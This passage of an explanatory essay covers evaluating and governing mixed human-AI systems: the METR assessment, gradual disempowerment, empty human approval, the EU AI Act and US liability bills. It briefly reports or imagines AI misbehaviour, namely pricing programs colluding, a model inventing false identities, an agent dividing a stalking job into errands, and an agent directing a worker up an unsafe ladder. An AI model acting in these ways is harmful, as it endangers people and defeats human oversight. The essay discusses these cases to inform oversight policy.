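Widening the boundary from a worker to a firm can change the result again. Suppose a team of programmers writes 10 updates a day and has time to review 12. If AI lets the team write 20, it can still release only 12, so its output rises by 20% even though it writes twice as many updates. If the new updates also take longer to review, output may not rise at all.

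Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck of this kind in data from 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but the gains only partly reached the firms' software output. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of updates needed revision. A trial that ended when the programmer finished writing the code would have missed the longer reviews and extra revisions.

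In September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. Part of its evidence came from five tasks that it ran on the model over ten business days. These tasks tested software, but METR was trying to judge the software's effect on a whole company of people and computers. METR also notes that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, so the summary isn't a general certificate of safety.

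METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the whole company. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Depending on the method, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

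This comes closer than any laboratory test to measuring what people and AI achieve together in real work. It is also much harder to check, because METR had no identical company without AI to compare Anthropic with, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Signs of general ability in a network

A company at least knows that it exists and can invite somebody in to assess it. Patchwork AGI might have no owner and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose looking for signs of ability in the network itself. The main one is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. To find out whether this is happening, they suggest monitoring:

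- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete;
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability;
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange a great deal of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

Testing agents one at a time could miss what they can do together. Suppose a sound report requires both reading maintenance records and interpreting pictures. One agent can only read the records, another can only interpret the pictures, and each is right 90% of the time. Tested alone, each scores 0% on the whole job. Together they succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, if their errors are independent and they pass on their findings accurately.

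Some dangers also arise only when there is more than one agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market, without messaging each other. Testing one of these programs alone would not reveal the problem, because it would have no other program to collude with.

The proposed signs are less convincing as evidence of *general* intelligence. Payroll software and a bank's computers may exchange large amounts of data for years without becoming an intelligence core. In the warehouse inspection, the group already does something that no AI agent in it can do alone, because none of the agents can walk into a building. To find out where an ability comes from, an evaluator would have to remove participants one at a time and repeat the task. If the group fails only when the photographer is removed, it lacks physical access,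 and the evaluator has learned little about how well the agents think together.

Because a patchwork could develop slowly, Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching trends as well as setting a threshold. This would require records of what agents do for many companies. An evaluator can't request those records from a developer the way METR requests access to a model.

### Choosing a test for the warehouse

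An evaluator with a limited budget has to start with the decision the test should inform. If the company is choosing between two models, testing them on photographs with confirmed damage is enough to eliminate a poor one. If it wants to let the agent hire people, the evaluator needs to see how the agent describes tasks and responds when a photographer objects. A simulated website and photographer are best for this, because the agent might ask a real photographer to climb an unsafe ladder.

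If the company wants to know whether to keep requiring the manager's approval, the evaluator can choose warehouses with known faults and compare the agent's reports before and after the manager has seen them. The manager should have his usual workload during the test. Someone who approves ten reports a day may catch mistakes that he would miss if he had to approve a thousand, with less than half a minute for each in an eight-hour day. As in the choice of suppliers, an evaluator who judged the manager only by what he did with the options in front of him would also miss whatever the agent had left out.

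The evaluator must also say in advance what "the AI alone" means. Without a photographer, the agent has only old maintenance records and may do hardly better than guessing, so almost any arrangement that includes people will seem to show synergy. If the photographer counts as one of the agent's tools, "the AI alone" includes the pictures. The agent might then get 70 of 100 roofs right, and the manager might raise that to 75 or lower it to 65. The comparison that includes the photographer is the useful one for a decision about the manager, because the company will need somebody to take pictures whether or not he approves the reports.

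These results will all go out of date, because the photographer changes with every job and the supplier may replace the model next month. The company should therefore repeat the cheap tests at every update and save the trials with managers for larger changes. If it can run only one test before the first inspection, it should probably choose the simulated hiring, because a fall from a ladder can't be undone, whereas a later inspection may still find a leak that the first one missed.

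## Who controls a mixed system and who answers for it

A simulated test may show that the warehouse agent sends people up unsafe ladders, but this helps the photographer only if somebody can stop the agent and has a reason to. People can often stop a system because it depends on their work or consent. If software can run without either, they may lose control of it even if it never disobeys them.

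### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about whole societies. They use "alignment" for how far any system gives people what they want, whether it is a program, a market or a state. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
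2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying against laws that protect staff.
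6. If this goes far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

Each AI system might do exactly what its user asked throughout.

The second premise matters most. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of US spending and about 60% of national income goes to labor. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to existing states funded by oil. Governments funded this way need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

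The main economic objection is that people can own things as well as work. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. AI then takes over all the work and raises output to 300. Wages fall to zero, but total human income triples. A 50% tax would raise 150 to share out, two and a half times what workers used to earn.

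Kulveit and colleagues reply that relying on the state in this way only shifts the burden. Governments used to depend on taxpayers, but most citizens would then depend on the government and have no work to withhold if it cut their payments. This reply works for people who own little, but it doesn't show that the owners would lose control too. According to the notes, the likelier danger is extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. The notes include a guess that scenarios in which AI does what its makers intend and everybody still loses power are ten times less likely than either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

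In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen told a story, recounted in JURIST, about a company that replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back all its own stock, so that it has no human owner. Dan-Cohen argued that corporate law did little to prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. But the shareholders would have to sell, and the story gives no reason why competition would force them to, since they can let software run the company and still keep the profits.

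Another objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and conflict that have usually accompanied new technology. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. There are already signs of resistance. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told US Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies can't be trusted to write the rules that protect the public (ARI, 2026).

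Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people could also lose their means of resistance, since a government with capable AI could predict protests and stop them early. People may therefore lose the chance to respond before the harm is obvious. This argument is a good reason to protect people's leverage while they still have it, but it is weaker as a forecast, because nobody has measured how strong the competitive pressure is compared with the resistance.

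### Refusal and replacement

Being part of a system doesn't give anyone control over it. A part has control only if it can refuse and the system can't easily replace it. Several familiar checks on companies and governments work this way:

| Who refuses | Why it matters now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on strike | The firm loses output | Software does the work |
| Customers who boycott a firm | The firm needs their money | People earn less and spend less |
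| Soldiers and police who reject an order | The government can't act without them | Autonomous units and surveillance replace them |
| Officials who won't apply a rule | Somebody has to carry it out | Software applies it without hesitating |

The photographer can refuse, but the median RentAHuman listing in February had 29 applicants. Suppose each has a 90% chance of refusing to climb an unsafe ladder, independently of the others. The chance that all 29 refuse is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the agent has about a 95% chance of finding somebody who will climb. Most applicants in this example would refuse, which protects them but hardly changes what the agent gets done.

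If the applicants refused together, as a union does, the company would lose its inspection. The law can also make a person hard to replace. If a warehouse report is legally valid only with a surveyor's signature, the surveyor has power over the inspection even if software could do the surveying. Many proposals for human oversight of AI rely on this kind of power, but the surveyor loses it by signing every report.

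### When approval is empty

Approval gives a person control only if they have enough time and information to find a mistake, and the authority to act on it. Even experts who have all three can follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

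| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

The experiment used 50 scans and no patients were waiting for a result, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic. They are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which AI helped radiologists find more cancers. AI advice can improve people's average results and still leave them poor at the overseer's job of catching the AI's mistakes.

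In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty software look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

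A company can get some of this evidence from its own records. If one warehouse report in 100 is wrong, a manager who catches every mistake has less than a 1% chance of reviewing 500 reports without sending any back. A manager who sends none back is probably missing mistakes, unless the agent makes far fewer than the company thinks.

A person whose approval is only a formality may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors,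 the autopilot switched off, and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over when their speed readings were unreliable.

Elish's account rests on a few well-documented accidents, so we can't infer from it how often people are blamed unfairly, but it describes the warehouse manager's position well. He signs the report, so his name is on the record if the roof leaks. He sees the report only after the visit, so the manager's approval could not prevent the photographer from falling off the ladder. To protect the photographer, somebody would have to approve the task description before the agent posts it.

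### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition closely follows the OECD's later one and leaves the manager, the photographer and the company's procedures outside the system. The Act includes people through the roles it gives them.

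A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage the risks, document the design and show that the system meets the requirements. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them.

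Article 14, on human oversight, applies to the same high-risk systems. Providers have to build them so that a person can:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

The deployer must then give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is a sensible answer to empty approval, but it deals mainly with the conditions for good oversight. A manager with training and a stop button might still approve a report about a roof that is about to fall in. Green's proposal would go further by requiring the company to show that such managers do catch mistakes.

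Finding a photographer could bring the warehouse agent's roof inspection under the Act's high-risk rules, even though inspecting a roof probably isn't a high-risk use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for choosing people for work, under a heading that also covers access to self-employment. An agent that ranks photographers by their profiles may therefore qualify, while one that takes the first applicant within five kilometres might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the company selects workers with a general-purpose agent that nobody sold for that purpose, it may also become the agent's provider, with all the provider's duties.

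The Act's rules begin at different times:

| Rules | Start date in the Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the rules for uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028. If the amendments have not become law, the duties for hiring systems have been in force since August 2026.

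*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises the Act for sorting AI by its use rather than by what it can do. It argues that this directs attention to particular products after developers have already made the important design choices. The criticism is fair for the high-risk list, but the Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, regardless of how the models are used.

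### What the US proposals would change

The United States has no comparable federal law. The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

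*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as the strongest of three serious proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, meaning people who neither made the model nor chose to use it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger rules.

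The draft would also let regulators require developers to keep a set level of "meaningful human oversight". If regulators measured this only by counting signatures, a developer could comply with the kind of approval that failed in the mammography experiment.

The liability rule addresses a gap in the EU's AI Act. The Act mostly sets requirements for companies to meet in advance, with fines if they don't, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation, which in Europe comes from other law. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which cover software sold after that date. Under these rules, an injured person will normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

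Two other American proposals deal with lawsuits. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems (Senate Judiciary Committee, *One Pager AI LEAD Act*). In the bill's text, an AI system may work together with "other hardware or software", and a deployer is a *person* who uses or operates the system (Senate Judiciary Committee). Like the EU's definition, this definition treats people as users of the system, not components of it.

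### If the photographer falls

Suppose the agent asks for close-up pictures of a skylight, and the only way up is a ladder with a cracked rung. The photographer climbs it, falls, and loses $50,000 in medical bills and earnings. Each of the other participants has something to say in their own defense:

| Who might answer | Reason to hold them responsible | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It ran the agent, owns the ladder and wanted the pictures | The photographer was an independent contractor who chose to climb |
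| The developer | Its model wrote a dangerous instruction | The company chose the job and the safeguards |
| The website | It found the worker and passed on the payment | Its terms leave responsibility with its users |
| The manager | He was in charge of the inspection | He never saw the task description |

The AI agent is missing from the table because it isn't a legal person and has no assets of its own. The company is the most natural defendant because it controlled the building and could have repaired the ladder. That would also be true if a human assistant had written the instruction.

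A court might also have to decide whether the photographer was an employee. In most US states, an employee can claim on the employer's insurance regardless of fault, but usually can't also sue the employer. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for calling it employment. If the agent gives the photographer a list of 40 required shots, the photographer is more like an employee than if it asks for "a few pictures of the roof". Courts have also considered control in cases about drivers who work through apps. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, partly because Uber controlled their fares and routes. An appeals court in Amsterdam decided the other way about similar drivers in January 2026.

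It may also be unclear who knew about the danger. One copy of the agent read about the cracked rung in the maintenance records, but another copy, which never saw them, wrote the task description. Negligence usually depends on what somebody knew or should have known, and here no single participant knew about both the crack and the task. JURIST describes a more sinister case, in which an agent divides the job of stalking someone into small errands and each worker reports one harmless detail. Courts have already faced this problem with large companies. In 1987 a US appeals court approved a trial judge's instruction that the Bank of New England knew everything its employees collectively knew. It is uncertain whether courts will combine the knowledge of software copies in the same way, but the company would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of its own maintenance records.

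Under a rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, the photographer could also bring a claim against the developer. The photographer didn't make the model or choose to use it, so "third party" seems to fit, though the developer might reply that anyone who accepts a job from an agent deals with it voluntarily. The developer would also dispute whether asking for a picture is an action *against* somebody. The claim would be stronger if the manager had told the agent to keep people off ladders, because the model would then clearly have departed from its orders by telling the photographer to climb one. If the manager had asked for the ladder himself, the instruction to climb would have been intended.

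Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault on the company, 30% on the developer and 10% on the photographer. If each pays only for its own share, the company owes $30,000 and the developer $15,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the photographer may never receive the $15,000. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may have to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. The company would pay the photographer $45,000 and bear the risk of the developer's bankruptcy. That seems fairer than leaving the risk with the photographer, who had no say in which model the company used.

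The photographer's claim depends on who controlled the danger and who could have prevented the fall. Whether the photographer was part of the intelligent system doesn't affect any of these results.

### Policies that follow from the three views

The separate-agent view supports limiting and testing models. The coalition letter calls for binding government standards and for independent evaluations before companies deploy a model, even for their own use. The SAFE AI Act draft would go further and let regulators limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. These measures suit dangers that come from the model wherever it is used, such as the tendency to invent false identities that appeared in the UK institute's test. They do little about dangers that come from the company using the model, as when a company with a careful model never repairs its ladders.

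On the social-technology view, the important decisions belong to firms and offices, so the rules should cover what they use AI for, whose work they feed into it and who can challenge the results. The EU's high-risk list mostly works this way, although writing it didn't require a theory of what AI is. Rules about uses protect the photographer in an ordinary inspection, but they protect people less well from an agent that does something nobody planned, as the software maintainer found in July 2026.

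The distributed view supports rules for networks. Evans and colleagues propose *institutional alignment*, relying on roles and procedures more than on the good character of each agent. A courtroom works because everyone knows what the judge and attorneys may do, whoever they are. They want AI systems to check each other in a similar way. For instance, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review another branch of government's risk assessments. Evans and colleagues also say that fear of a single superhuman mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist".

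That last criticism is too broad. Limits on models also deal with things that single agents have already done, so they would be useful even if a titanic mind never appears. The proposal has a practical weakness, since copies of one model can make the same mistakes and an auditor may share the faults of the system it audits. Institutions for AI agents would therefore need rules about which models may check which others.

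*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) offers a more detailed design in which separate agents must write a plan, carry it out and judge the result, under contracts enforced by a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant can alter). Ruan works for the foundation developing the platform, and the paper supports the design with a worked example, not a trial. Roles can also be separated without a blockchain. The warehouse company could have one agent write the task description and a different model check it for danger, and could pass any disagreement to a person.

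Ruan also wants AI agents to become legally identifiable businesses. This could help an injured worker find out whom to sue, but it could also protect the people behind the agent. If the agent is its own company with $500 in its wallet, the photographer's claim for $50,000 is nearly worthless. Such a law would need to require insurance, or make the owner pay what the agent can't.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues combine parts of several views. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and design checks and balances among all four. They say this category describes what the systems do and doesn't make them persons. The distinction is important in court because a firm could otherwise argue that its software is an independent actor and deserves the blame.

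### Where the policies agree and compete

All three approaches need good records. A log of which copy asked for the skylight picture and what it had read would help a developer improve its tests, a court divide the blame, and a network's operator find the handover that failed. People in each camp can also support incident reporting, outside inspectors and a reliable way to stop an agent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. A regulator could collect those figures without deciding whether the software is an agent.

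The approaches compete for inspectors, money and time in Congress, and sometimes one measure makes another less worthwhile. If companies post a million physical tasks a year through AI agents, and one in 10,000 causes an injury that costs $50,000, the injuries cost $5 million a year.

- If a person checks every task description for $3, the checks cost $3 million and prevent 80% of the injuries, which saves $4 million.
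- If the developer improves the model for $500,000 and prevents half the injuries, this saves $2.5 million.
- After the improvement, the same checks would still cost $3 million but would save only another $2 million.

The checks save more than they cost only if the developer does nothing, though a legislature may reasonably require them anyway because the harm of a broken leg isn't only financial. Who pays for injuries also affects who tries to prevent them. If the companies pay for every injury, the developer has little reason to improve the model unless its customers insist. The companies have little reason to check if the developer pays for everything. Dividing the cost gives both a reason to act, but each may do too little because the other bears part of the loss.

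The numbers would be different for a danger that only one side can know about. The company has a record that a ladder in this warehouse has a cracked rung, and the developer couldn't learn that by improving the model. A single customer can't detect a habit that shows up only across thousands of runs, but the developer can. Who can know about each danger is a better guide to dividing the work than any of the three views.

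According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the best models would probably have changed several times by then. But the warehouse company can move its approval step this week. For a few dollars a job, somebody who has read the maintenance records can check each task description before the agent posts it and cancel any task that needs the ladder.
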